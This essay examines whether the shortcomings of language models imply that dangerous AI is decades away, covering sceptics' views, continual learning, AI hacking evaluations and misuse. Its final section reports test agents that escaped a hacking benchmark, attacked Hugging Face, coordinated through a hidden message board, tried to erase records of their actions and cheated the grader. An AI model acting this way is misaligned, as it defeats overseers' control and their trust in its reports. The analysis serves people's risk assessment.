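# Whether the limits of language models mean dangerous AI is decades away

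## The argument from language-model limits to distant danger

Large language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Companies have made them more capable mostly by making them larger and training them on more text, and people who study AI disagree about how far that method can go. Many think it will never produce a machine with the general intelligence of a person. Some infer from this that AI capable of causing a catastrophe must be decades away, a step referred to here as the long-timelines inference.

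The blogger Scott Alexander gives a bare version of the argument in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026): language models can never become generally intelligent, so general intelligence needs a "new paradigm" (a different basic way of building AI), so it is too far off to be worth worrying about. Alexander wrote this version in order to attack it, and sceptics usually claim less in their own words. In *Game over. AGI is not imminent* (2025), Gary Marcus listed several disappointments from that year: a study by Apple researchers in which models trained to reason still failed on problems unlike their training data, a late and underwhelming GPT-5, and a remark by the machine-learning researcher Andrej Karpathy that general intelligence was a decade away. Marcus concluded that anyone who expects the current approach to get close is deluded. He pointed to his own alternative strategy from 2020,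 but did not estimate how long it would take or discuss danger. The only timeline in the post is Karpathy's decade, which is much shorter than the "decades" in the claim that dangerous AI is decades away.

### The terms

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers (its parameters), that engineers train to predict text. The training program shows the network a passage, the network assigns a probability to every possible next fragment, and the program adjusts the parameters to make the fragment that actually came next slightly more probable. The program repeats this an enormous number of times. Developers then train the network further to follow instructions, reason at length before answering and use tools. Nicholas Carlini's *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek made its reasoning model r1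 by giving an existing model hard problems and training it towards what it did when it got the answer right and away from what it did when it got the answer wrong. So "it only predicts text" is a poor description of the finished product, though it was a fair one of the first stage.

Scaling means improving a model with more computation, data and parameters without changing the basic method. According to Carlini, the most expensive training run of 2019, for GPT-2, cost a few tens of thousands of dollars, and the largest runs five years later cost a few tens of millions, roughly a thousand times as much. Carlini calls this brute force and compares it with the American space programme, whose share of the federal budget rose tenfold in three years and fourfold in the next four, then halved within five years and never recovered. Scaling could also stop because the money or data ran out, regardless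 of what the method could achieve in principle.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, has no agreed definition. Noema's *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* gives a common one, AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities. The slightly more practical definition used here is AI that can learn and do nearly all the intellectual work people can. Dangerous AI means AI able to cause a catastrophe, either because people lose control of it or because somebody uses it to do harm. Whether AI must be AGI to be dangerous is disputed, so these definitions leave that question open.

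Timelines are estimates of when some level of AI will arrive. People tend to give them as a single year, which hides how the probability is spread over time. "AGI in 2045" might mean near certainty that AGI won't arrive before 2040, or it might mean an even chance by 2045 and a one-in-five chance within the next five years. Someone deciding how worried to be would treat the two very differently. Carlini's own timeline, from March 2025, is honest about its uncertainty. Carlini would not have been surprised if language models outdid human experts at most economically useful mental work within three to five years, or if, after five years, they had only become cheaper and somewhat better.

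### The four premises

To get from the limits of language models to a distant catastrophe, an arguer needs something like the following.

1. Scaling language models will not reach general intelligence.
2. Only general intelligence is dangerous on a catastrophic scale.
3. Finding a successor, meaning whatever method would do what language models are unable to do, will take decades.
4. Turning a successor into a powerful system, once somebody has found it, will take decades.

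The conclusion follows from (1) and (2) together with either (3) or (4). If (1) is false, language models might come near a person's range themselves, perhaps soon. If (2) is false, a language model that never comes near that range might still be enough for a catastrophe. If (3) and (4) are both false, a laboratory could find the missing method next year and have a powerful system running a few years later.

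The two delays add up, so twelve years of searching for a successor and twelve of building it would also put the danger more than two decades off, though neither delay is that long by itself. Anyone relying on this has to defend two moderate delays instead of one long one, which doesn't look any easier. The total also depends on when the search begins, which could be before language models stall. Alexander supposes that if scaling ever stopped producing gains, the leading companies would spend a few months trying proposals they already had.

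Nearly all the public argument is about premise (1). Carlini, who used to believe it, explains its intuitive appeal with an analogy. Someone trying to reach the Moon can get closer by building taller towers, and closer still with a hot-air balloon, but only a rocket will get there. Language models may be like the balloon. Carlini replies that physics explains why balloons can't reach the Moon, but nobody has found a comparable law for language models. Instead, he says, critics have repeatedly named things the models would never do, and the models have then done them, at least in part.

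Even if this picture is right, it doesn't imply a date for dangerous AI. People first flew in balloons in 1783 and first walked on the Moon in 1969, so a believer in long timelines can fairly say that the wrong method can come long before the right one. But nobody could have worked out the length of that gap by studying balloons. It depended on the state of chemistry, metallurgy and electronics, and on how badly two governments wanted to reach the Moon. Premises (3) and (4) similarly concern researchers, money, machines and the difficulty of an unsolved problem, and the mistakes language models make are only indirect evidence about any of these.

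I know of no count of how often people skip them, and I would distrust one because so much of this argument takes place in passing remarks.

Steven Byrnes (2023), in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, called the inference from "language models will fall short" to "the worry is mistaken" a rampant misconception, and Alexander calls the argument popular. The people who worry may be partly to blame. Byrnes noticed that many of them, when asked, would give at least a 50% chance that dangerous AI would be quite unlike a language model, yet they talked and worked as though it would certainly be one. To people who have only heard the danger described as a bigger chatbot, premise (1) sounds like a complete rebuttal.

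### The inference as a probability

Hardly anyone is certain about premise (1), so it helps to restate the matter in probabilities. Fix a date. Let p be the chance that language models suffice for general intelligence. Let F_L be the chance that dangerous AI arrives by the date if they do suffice, and F_S the chance that it arrives by then if they don't and the field needs a successor. The overall chance of dangerous AI by that date is then

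p × F_L + (1 − p) × F_S

This is the rule for averaging over two cases. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose F_L is 0.8, F_S is 0.3, and p is 0.5. The total is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55. If a sceptic then proved that language models will never suffice, p would drop to 0 and the total would fall to 0.30. That fall is large enough to matter to anyone planning around such numbers, but it still leaves a substantial chance of dangerous AI.

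If the sceptic wins the argument about language models completely, p is zero and the whole estimate is F_S, which that argument did not address. To bring the total below 5 per cent, the sceptic must then use premises (3) and (4) to show that F_S is below 5 per cent. Premise (2) matters here too, because if it is false, F_S has to include the chance that a language model short of general intelligence does the damage, which makes F_S higher. Any remaining doubt about (1) also raises the total. With F_L still at 0.8, a sceptic who is only 90 per cent sure that language models fall short still gets 8 per cent from the first term alone, even if no successor ever turns up.

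F_S can change along with p, because a reason for doubting language models may also be a reason to think a successor is near or far. Someone who believes that the human brain relies on a great many undiscovered principles should lower both p and F_S, and for that person the long-timelines inference comes close to succeeding. Its support then comes from the belief about the brain, though, and would be just as strong if language models had never existed. Byrnes, by contrast, gives language models little chance of leading to dangerous AI, but also thinks that with better algorithms, the amount of computation behind GPT-4, the leading model of early 2023, or even far less, would be plenty for a world-changing AI. On that view, p is low and premise (4) looks weak.

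### Where the dispute began

People worried about AI catastrophe before language models existed, and others were already replying that the danger was too distant to worry about. IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* answered that reply before the current argument over language models began. After ChatGPT, people gave a different reason for thinking the danger was distant.

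Byrnes, who works full-time on the risks of advanced AI, named and rejected the new version of the argument in April 2023, although he was himself sceptical of language models. He called himself an "LLM plateau-ist", someone who expects language models to level off before they become transformative AI, his term for AI that would radically change the world. (In June 2026 he added a note regretting the word "plateau". He had meant that language models would stay bad at certain important things however much they improved at others, just as chess engines improve with every release and still aren't going to take over the world.) He felt safe in saying that transformative AI would not arrive in 2023, and probably not in 2024, but he was not confident about later years. The field had changed beyond recognition in the previous ten or twenty years, and he thought another ten or twenty could be enough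 to invent, refine and scale up methods that barely existed yet. This is loose evidence. It supports being unsure about the next two decades, which is all Byrnes claimed, but gives no reason to expect an early arrival. He also said he would have been slightly less worried about catastrophe if he had thought plain language models were sufficient for transformative AI, so their limits did not reassure him about that risk either.

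He cited essays by Venkatesh Rao and Sarah Constantin as examples of the mistake, but neither fits the pattern quite as neatly as he suggested.

Rao's argument in *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism* is mainly about concepts and hardly touches on dates. Rao accepts ordinary fears about AI, such as drones that kill more efficiently or trading programs that lose billions, and regards them as engineering risks. He rejects a special fear of superintelligence. In his view, words like "general intelligence" and "intentionality" mean something only when applied to a being with experiences, meaning that there is "something it is like" to be that being, in the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase. Rao argues that a model trained on scraped internet text has no coherent experience of a world, so talk of a superintelligent version of it is nonsense. A robot with a body and a place in the world might come closer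 to having such experience, and keeping its aims in line with ours might eventually become a real problem, but he considers reaching that point about as likely as discovering that ghosts are real.

In a LessWrong comment on the essay, Byrnes had already summarized this argument as saying that "transformers will not scale to AGI", that worry is therefore silly, and, incidentally, that another route will work. (Transformers are the type of neural network inside today's language models.) He admitted to having skimmed the essay, and his summary misses its main point, which is that the thing people fear is incoherent. But he did find a weakness in the argument: if AGI requires robot bodies, people can build robots, and Rao offers very little argument for the slim odds he gives. An earlier step is also weak, because Rao's case depends on ruling out a machine that can plan and act well enough to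 be catastrophic without having any experiences. Such a machine might be possible, much as a chess program wins without experiences.

Constantin (2023), in *Why I Am Not An AI Doomer*, comes closer to the real inference. By Byrnes's account, she agreed that AGI is possible, that by default it kills everyone, and that making it value human life is hard or perhaps impossible. She denied only that scaling language models would produce it soon. Byrnes thought she should have picked a different title, and a reader on LessWrong made the same complaint, saying that someone with those views should still be very worried. Unlike most people who argue this way, Constantin gave a reason for premise (3). She wrote that the missing advance would have to come from "rare maverick dreamer types" willing to work for years in obscurity, and that there might be few enough of them that others could talk them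 out of it. Even so, the person who shared the essay on LessWrong summed up her expectation as more than ten years, which is again well short of "decades".

About a year later, in *Rethinking AI*, Constantin took back much of the essay and said she expected the industry to build fully intelligent minds sooner or later. She still thought that mastery of the physical world requires experiments in it, and that the models of the day lacked some ingredient of goal-seeking. But she thought she had been wrong to assume that departing from the prevailing approach would be career suicide and that nobody would fund it. Investors had since put $675 million into the robot maker Figure AI, and Richard Sutton, who wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, had co-founded a company to pursue AGI. One person's change of mind proves little, and funded research may still fail, but these developments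 remove the reason she had given for expecting hardly anyone to pursue other approaches.

In May 2026 Alexander returned to the argument and challenged the inference from the limits of language models to a distant danger. He thinks language models may well reach AGI, but he grants for the sake of argument that they won't, and asks how new a paradigm the field would then need. By his account, sceptics disagree about this. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks the first AGIs may still come out of deep learning, the broad method of training many-layered networks that includes language models, while Marcus expects a combination of deep learning with something else. Based on the time since the last breakthroughs of each size, Alexander roughly estimates a one-in-four chance of the next within three to five years. Even if that estimate is unreliable, any estimate of the wait depends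 on which advance is needed, and the claim that "language models will never be AGI" does not specify one.

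## What it means to say language models will not reach general intelligence

Someone who says that language models will never be AGI could mean any of at least four things.

- Bigger text predictors will not do. More text and more compute fall short if developers add nothing else.
- The full package will not do. Text predictors fall short even after developers add reinforcement learning (training that rewards success), tools such as a web browser, and notes that persist between sessions.
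- No transformer will do, whatever developers train it on.
- No deep network will do, whatever its internal design.

Today's language models are transformers, and transformers are deep networks, so anyone who accepts a claim on this list has to accept the ones above it, but not necessarily the ones below it. For example, showing that text prediction alone hits a limit is not a reason to give up on deep networks.

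In the comments on *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, one reader similarly distinguished three versions of the claim. Another replied that all three were more or less true, but feared that various people already knew most of what is needed to build AGI. So someone can be thoroughly sceptical of language models and still expect AGI soon.

The claim about bigger text predictors now matters least, because no leading company relies on text prediction alone. LeCun doesn't always make clear which claim he means. *AMI not AGI?*, a post on the blog Language Log, transcribes a May 2025 interview in which he said that "just scaling up" language models would not reach human-level AI. In *AI for the Real World*, a 2026 interview by an investor in his new company, he said that today's models would absolutely not get there. That is a much stronger claim, because today's models include the reasoning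 and the tools.

### How far back a successor would branch off

Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* offers a useful way to compare these claims. It arranges the discoveries behind current models as an evolutionary tree: neural networks in the 1950s, networks with several layers in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer and the language model in 2017, training on human feedback (which turned text predictors into chatbots that follow instructions) in 2022, and reasoning before answering in 2024. All of today's chatbots share a recent ancestor, and Alexander asks how far back a successor's line would split from theirs.

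| What will not do | What a successor could still keep | What somebody would have to find |
|---|---|---|
| Bigger text predictors alone | The transformer language model (2017) | Another stage of training, like those of 2022 and 2024 |
| The full package | The transformer, and perhaps much of the training | A different way to train it, or a way for it to go on learning |
| Any transformer | Deep learning (2010) | A new network design |
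| Any deep network | Neural networks (1950s), or less | A new basic method of learning |

If the first row is right, someone may already have found what was missing, whereas if the last row is right, most AI work of the past fifteen years would turn out not to be on the path to general intelligence.

The tree shows how closely technologies are related, but not how long it will take to get from one to the next, since even a small change can be hard to find. Another flaw in the tree, which Alexander doesn't discuss, is that technologies often merge after separating, whereas species rarely do. Some of the proposed successors to language models, for example, combine a language model with something else.

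### A plateau and a missing ability

Sceptics also disagree about how language models will fall short. Some think the models might stop improving, while others think they might keep improving for decades without ever acquiring something essential.

Byrnes withdrew the word "plateau" in June 2026 because he had meant that language models lack an ability. He compared them to chess engines, which keep getting better at chess but can't answer sports trivia. "Plateau" would be an odd description of such an engine, even though its score would stay at 50 per cent on a test with half chess puzzles and half sports trivia.

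Someone who expects the world to run out of text or chips is predicting a plateau, so rising scores count against that view. They are only weak evidence against the view that language models "aren't built right" for certain work, because people who hold it expect most scores to rise anyway. That makes the second view harder to disprove, but also easier to hold for bad reasons, since a sceptic can always say that the latest achievement wasn't the essential one. Sceptics can avoid this problem by naming the missing ability, and a task that depends on it, before anyone has tried the task.

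### What the sceptics think is missing

LeCun thinks language models will not reach general intelligence because they can't predict how actions would change the physical world. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes his definition of a "world model" as a system that takes the present state of the world and an imagined action, and predicts the state that would follow. A machine with such a model can predict the results of a plan before acting on it. LeCun thinks text is too poor a source to learn this from. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about 10^14 bytes through the eyes (16,000 waking hours, with about two million nerve fibres each carrying a byte a second), about as much data as all the text used to train a large language model.

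The byte count is not a strong argument, because video repeats itself far more than text does, and people blind from birth become as intelligent as anyone else. LeCun's argument about method is better. If you let go of a pen balanced on your hand, you can predict that it will fall but not in which direction. A network that has to predict every pixel of the next video frame therefore uses its capacity on details it can't predict. LeCun says he lost about ten years to this approach. His alternative, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts an abstract summary of what comes next and leaves out the unpredictable details. One such system, V-JEPA 2, trained on over a million hours of video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then plan how a robot arm should pick up and place objects in two laboratories that had supplied none of its data.

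V-JEPA 2 is a transformer, and its developers connected it to a language model so that it could answer questions about videos. LeCun mainly rejects predicting every detail of the data, although Alexander's tree shows him parting from the mainstream at "LLMs/transformers". The successor he proposes to language models could keep more of the existing technology than the tree suggests.

Marcus thinks that language models lack symbolic structure, the explicit rules and variables that ordinary programs use. An addition program works on numbers of any length because it applies the same rule to whatever digits it receives, but a network that has learned addition from examples may fail on sums longer than those it was trained on. Marcus would combine networks with symbolic programs.

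François Chollet, who designed a well-known set of puzzles for testing AI, defines intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills, given what a system already knows and how much practice it gets. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top rank of human players at the video game StarCraft II, but it began by imitating 971,000 recorded human games, and needing that much practice counts heavily against it under Chollet's definition. A system that learns inefficiently may still acquire a skill, though, if a company can pay for enough practice, as DeepMind did.

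Ruthenis (2025), in *A Bear Case*, argues that language models fall short because they lose direction. On this account, a language model has memorised a huge number of templates and can handle tasks that stay close to them. Real agency requires staying on target after a task has grown far more complicated than any template, and Ruthenis thought the models of March 2025 were as bad at this as those of 2022. Ruthenis admits not knowing how big a change would fix the problem. It might be "a slight tweak to the LLM architecture" or a completely new mixture of networks and symbols, and these possibilities are at opposite ends of Alexander's tree.

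LeCun and Marcus often appear together in lists of experts who doubt language models, which makes them seem to agree more than they do. Training on video in the right way could supply most of what is missing if LeCun is right, but not if Marcus is. Their agreement that something is missing is therefore weak evidence for any particular estimate of how much.

### Whether a model can go on learning

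The most detailed argument builds on Byrnes's own diagnosis. A language model's parameters stay fixed once training ends, so whatever it picks up during a job has to fit in its context window, the text it can process at once, including any notes it has written. Byrnes (2026) argues in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* that no amount of such text can substitute for learning. He contrasts language models with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that started from random play and changed its own parameters over millions of games against itself. He also contrasts them with people, since no system of notes would let a 15-year-old skip the twenty years it takes to become a world expert at 35.

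Byrnes imagines that developers remove linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, from a model's training text, then put a pile of linear algebra textbooks in the finished model's context window. He predicts that the model could not solve hard problems that the books don't answer. A language model writes one fragment of text at a time, and for each fragment it passes the contents of the window through a fixed number of layers. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires knowing what a matrix is. Byrnes thinks there are more of these steps than the layers can get through. He also thinks that taking notes doesn't help, because the model reads its notes with the same parameters and layers it used to read the textbooks.

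One critic, commenting below the essay, replied that notes do carry understanding forward. Once a model writes down a conclusion that took every layer to reach, its earliest layers can read it at the next step, and reinforcement learning could teach the model to write explanations that suit it. The critic granted that current models are bad at this, and by the end of the exchange had come to find the idea a bit less plausible, but still doubted that automating AI research would require anything as deep as a new linear algebra. Another reader attributed the obstacle to the transformer's fixed depth, which might not limit a network that carried an internal state from step to step. In that case, Byrnes's diagnosis would be about transformers, and a successor could keep the rest of deep learning.

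*Prosaic Continual Learning* argues for notes on practical grounds. Newer models handle them better. For example, Claude ignores an irrelevant note about an apple, while Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, keeps bringing it up. The essay predicts that such memory will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027. Byrnes could accept this, because his claim is about building new concepts, not keeping track of facts.

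The alternative to notes is to change the parameters, by training the model again on what it has produced. Without some check on the output this gains nothing, and a little algebra shows why. Let p(x) be the probability that the model gives answer x to some question, and q(x) the probability after retraining on a very large sample of its own answers. Training looks for the q that makes the average penalty

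−Σ p(x) log q(x)

as small as possible, and the minimum is at q = p. The best possible result of the retraining is the model that the developers already had.

Real training departs from this ideal. A limited sample misses rare answers, so they can vanish over many rounds, which is one form of model collapse. Developers also tend to sample in a way that favours a model's most likely answers, and retraining on those samples makes these answers even more likely, whether or not they are right. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 60 per cent of the time and the right one 40 per cent, and the sampling squares these probabilities before rescaling them to add up to one. The right answer falls to 31 per cent after one round of retraining and 16 per cent after two. If the model had favoured the right answer instead, that answer would have risen to 69 per cent and then 84.

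The result changes if a checker filters the model's answers before they are used for training. If the model that is right 40 per cent of the time is sampled normally, and a checker keeps 90 per cent of its right answers and 30 per cent of its wrong ones, right answers make up 67 per cent of the training data after one round and 86 per cent after two. The improvement comes from information in the checker that the model didn't have.

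Experiments support this, with limits. In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to add numbers of three to seven digits, then had them produce their own training data for longer sums. When a model answered the longer sums directly and trained on its answers, it improved little or not at all. The researchers then had it add short blocks of digits, joined the results, and discarded every case in which a carry crossed from one block to the next. Trained on that data, the models extended their range over eight rounds to sums of up to 23 digits, including sums with the carries that the filter had removed.

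Their other tasks showed the method's weaknesses. In a maze task, a model that began with 99.4 per cent accuracy on single rooms ended with 81 per cent on mazes of two to thirteen rooms, while one that began with 80 per cent ended with 19. In a task about finding the longest run of a repeated symbol, accuracy fell almost to zero on kinds of runs that the joined examples could never contain. The researchers tested tiny models on toy problems and supplied the rules for joining and filtering. Marcus could fairly point out that those rules are symbolic structure.

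A faulty checker also limits progress. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) shows this for linear regression, which fits straight-line relationships to data. Retraining on checked synthetic data helps at first, but in the long run it pulls the model towards whatever the checker treats as true, so the gains level off or reverse unless the checker is perfect. The danger is greater when a model judges its own output, since this can amplify its biases, as the survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) describes a method that uses no outside judge. It keeps a question that the model has invented only if the answer is reproducible and doesn't depend on the wording, and then drops the questions that the model always gets right. These tests catch inconsistent answers but can miss errors that the model makes consistently.

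A reader offered Byrnes a successful mathematical system as a counterexample. He answered that it relied on Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, whereas people did mathematics for centuries without one. This is true, though those people had colleagues to find their mistakes and could test their results in practice, for example by seeing whether a bridge stood. A language model's developers can also add new information from experiments, test results and users' corrections. Another suggestion from one of his readers was to count the whole series of models as the learner, since each new version trains partly on what happened to the previous one. Byrnes replies that such proposals might or might not work, but that the learning would then come from the code that gathers data and updates the parameters, not from anything the model had picked up by imitation. He expects somebody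 to invent real continual learning sooner or later. It is still disputed whether checks and new data can keep a language model building concept on concept without limit, or only as far as its work can be checked.

### The diagnoses after 2026

Ruthenis's predictions fit the evidence of 2026 least well. In March 2025 Ruthenis wrote that software agents break down when a codebase becomes complex enough, and predicted that language models would remain tools, unable to carry a job through from start to finish. By late 2026 language models often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Huamani and Ortutay (2026), in *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, reported that Claude was leading 26 per cent of Anthropic's research and development on models, meaning it could do most of a given task from a high-level instruction while people supervised.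 Supervised work involves less autonomy than Ruthenis had in mind, but it is hard to reconcile with the prediction that models would be unable to carry a job through.

Language models' success at long tasks is weaker evidence against Byrnes's theory. A reader suggested that ten years ago Byrnes would have used the same argument to rule out AI doing eight-hour programming jobs. He answered that a person who had read two billion lines of code, which would take a century of reading around the clock, could do those jobs without learning anything new. This is consistent with his theory, but if recombining known ideas can accomplish this much, machines that can't form new ones could still be very capable.

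In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean long. Zvi (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week earlier forecasters had still expected a solution in 2035.

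Ruthenis predicted that reports of AI producing innovations by itself would turn out to be misleading or cherry-picked. This proof doesn't quite refute that, because Alpöge guided the work. But Ruthenis also wrote that if AI solved mathematics, the other predictions might no longer hold. One theorem doesn't meet that condition, but it comes close enough that the 2025 forecast needs revising.

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the result amazing and argued that current AI could not have achieved it without months of expert human guidance. This is a good reason not to call Claude an AGI. It is weaker support for the view that language models lack symbolic structure, since the proof contains a huge amount of correct symbolic reasoning. Marcus could answer that Lean is a symbolic program, so a language model working with Lean is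 a hybrid of the sort he recommends. In October, after OpenAI released a batch of new mathematical results, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* that the system might be a real step towards AGI or just a clever use of Lean and synthetic data, and that OpenAI had disclosed too little to tell which. But if a language model with a proof checker counts as a hybrid, the kind of system Marcus wants already partly exists, and his diagnosis no longer suggests a long wait for AGI.

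In his 2026 interview, LeCun made an exception for coding and mathematics, arguing that reasoning in those fields largely consists of manipulating symbols. So neither the software nor the proof counts against his main claim. But he also says language models are "completely incapable" of predicting the consequences of their actions, which is hard to believe of a program that spends a day changing software and ends up with something that works. A programming agent can, however, run the code and look at the result instead of predicting it. The operator of a chemical plant can't experiment so freely, and whether LeCun is right about physical work depends on cases like that one.

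These results also do not refute Ruthenis's prediction that reinforcement learning will not carry over to fields where answers are hard to check, because code and mathematics are the fields where checking is easiest. Yudkowsky, who is alarmed by the Riemann proof, makes nearly the same distinction. He expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, and he counts improving AI among those things. The results do not answer Chollet's complaint either, since nobody judged the proof or the software by how little practice went into it.

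Byrnes wrote in the spring that mathematicians seemed to agree that language models had not come up with useful new conceptual frames. Someone should ask them again after October and November, though it may take years to tell which ideas in a proof of that length are new and worth keeping. Byrnes's linear algebra experiment would give a clearer answer, but a developer would have to train a large model from scratch on data that excludes a whole field of mathematics. That would be expensive and result in a worse product, and nobody had tried it when he proposed it.

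## Whether AI has to be general to be dangerous

The sceptics' conclusion that we are safe for now depends on premise (2), that only general intelligence is dangerous on a catastrophic scale. They need this premise even if they are right that language models will never go on learning for years as people do, or predict how an action would change the physical world. Many dangerous machines have no intelligence. In 2017, malware called NotPetya did about $10 billion of damage to companies around the world, by a White House estimate, though it could only spread and destroy data.

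People who argue about whether AI is dangerous mean at least three kinds of danger, and they often don't make clear which. A sceptic might still fairly answer that nobody meant the kind just described.

- Misuse: people use an AI system to do serious harm that they couldn't have done, or couldn't have afforded, without it.
- Loss of control: an AI system does serious harm that nobody asked for, and the people responsible for it fail to stop it in time. The system may be superb at some things and hopeless at others.
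- Takeover: a system better than people at nearly everything gains power over them, and they can't get it back.

Misuse takes the least ability, because a person can supply whatever the machine lacks. The person can choose the target and notice when a plan has gone wrong, so the machine only has to be good at the part that was too hard or too expensive. A system that is out of control has to keep going, get past the barriers in its way and do the harm before anyone stops it, all without a person's help. But it can fail at most of what it tries, and its aim doesn't have to make sense. A takeover would require far more ability. The system would have to keep beating people who knew what it was doing, while somebody or something kept the power stations and chip factories running.

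### Misuse

The best evidence on misuse concerns attacks on computers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, builds imitation company networks and measures how far AI agents can break into them. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a network that imitated a small, weakly defended company, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI then built harder networks.

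The journalist Ana Maria Constantin reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) that the hardest network, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. AISI built it with a security firm, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on defending their computers, reviewed the design. Earlier networks contained a weak route planted for the models to find, but Zero Energy didn't, so a model had to find a weakness that the builders didn't know about.

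OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with a median time of 42.6 hours and a median cost of $429. GPT-6.2 Astra, which AISI tested in November, succeeded in all 12 runs, with medians of 15.4 hours and $168. Its fastest run took a little over five hours and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier tests. AISI's chief executive said he had expected the network to hold for much longer.

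The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. AISI switched off the safeguards that make the public versions refuse such work, no human defenders were watching the network, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than the testers had intended. The result therefore shows that the models have the skill, but not what a criminal with an ordinary subscription could do to a company with an alert security team. The safeguards also depend on developers keeping control of their models, and anyone can download an open model and try to train its refusals away. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) predicts that many other models, including open-source ones, will soon have comparable abilities.

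Hacking also doesn't seem to require the abilities that language models are said to lack. OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability as "Critical", its highest level, if the model can, without human help, either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. AISI thinks its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models have reached this level. Neither ability requires a model to understand how a pen falls or to spend twenty years becoming an expert. Breaking into a network is software work, for which LeCun himself makes an exception.

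A model also doesn't have to be good at everything within hacking to be dangerous, because an attacker may need only one success. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems and failed the other 140. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

The evidence from outside the laboratory is less dramatic. At the start of November, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in attacks over the following months, though experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the large number of newly discovered flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). But three weeks later, the agency said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, and organisations in several sectors had reported incidents (Martin, 2026,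 *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). One of the attack programs involved was reportedly behind a break-in at the European Commission.

Much of what the NCSC reported also supported the sceptics. None of the weaknesses that attackers exploited was new. The tools gave them nothing that a typical attacker couldn't already get, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. The attacks were also noisy, which made them easy to detect. AI had changed the speed, persistence and price of attacks.

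Those changes can matter more than novelty. Skilled attackers are scarce, and many badly defended organisations have been safe mainly because nobody had the time to attack them. At the median price of the GPT-6.2 Astra runs, ten thousand attempts would cost about $1.7 million, which a criminal gang could afford as well as a government. This is only an illustration, because real networks differ from the test and many would withstand the attack.

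None of this has been a catastrophe yet, and it may never become one. Defenders have the same technology, and Horne noted that the maintainers of Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month. But David Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, expects attackers to gain more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences aren't yet mature enough to rely on. The NCSC forecasts in *Cyber chief* that Britain will face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. That forecast may be wrong, but it could come true without a successor to the language model, depending on how fast defenders work and what attackers want.

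The argument is weaker outside computing. Making a biological weapon requires laboratory work, so LeCun's objection that language models don't understand the physical world is stronger there. But a person could do the laboratory work and use the model for the rest.

### Loss of control

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on a set of hacking problems when some of the agents broke out of the test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An unreleased OpenAI research model was responsible for most of the activity. Roughly 700 agents took part in the attack, and some of the models tried to delete or alter records of what they had done, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*. Hugging Face counted more than 17,600 hacking actions in the attack, which ran from 9 to 13 July, according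 to Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*.

The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data. Some then turned back to OpenAI's internal network and gained administrator rights over a research cluster, though no person had told the agents to do any of this.

OpenAI traced the trouble to May, when agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving each other messages in shared internal software. Some staff noticed this late that month, but the people who dealt with a related fault in July didn't know how much it mattered. They rebuilt the software, which happened to wipe the messages. By 8 July the agents had a new message board. An alert led OpenAI's security team to the agents on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion.

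The agents attacked Hugging Face to pass the test. The test had 898 problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the problems that the agents discussed on the message board. Most of the agents had already obtained the answer they needed by cheating. But some had read online that the grading program also checked how an answer had been reached, and in many cases agents went on attacking Hugging Face for days to satisfy that check. OpenAI's version of the program didn't include it, and the break-in didn't improve any agent's score.

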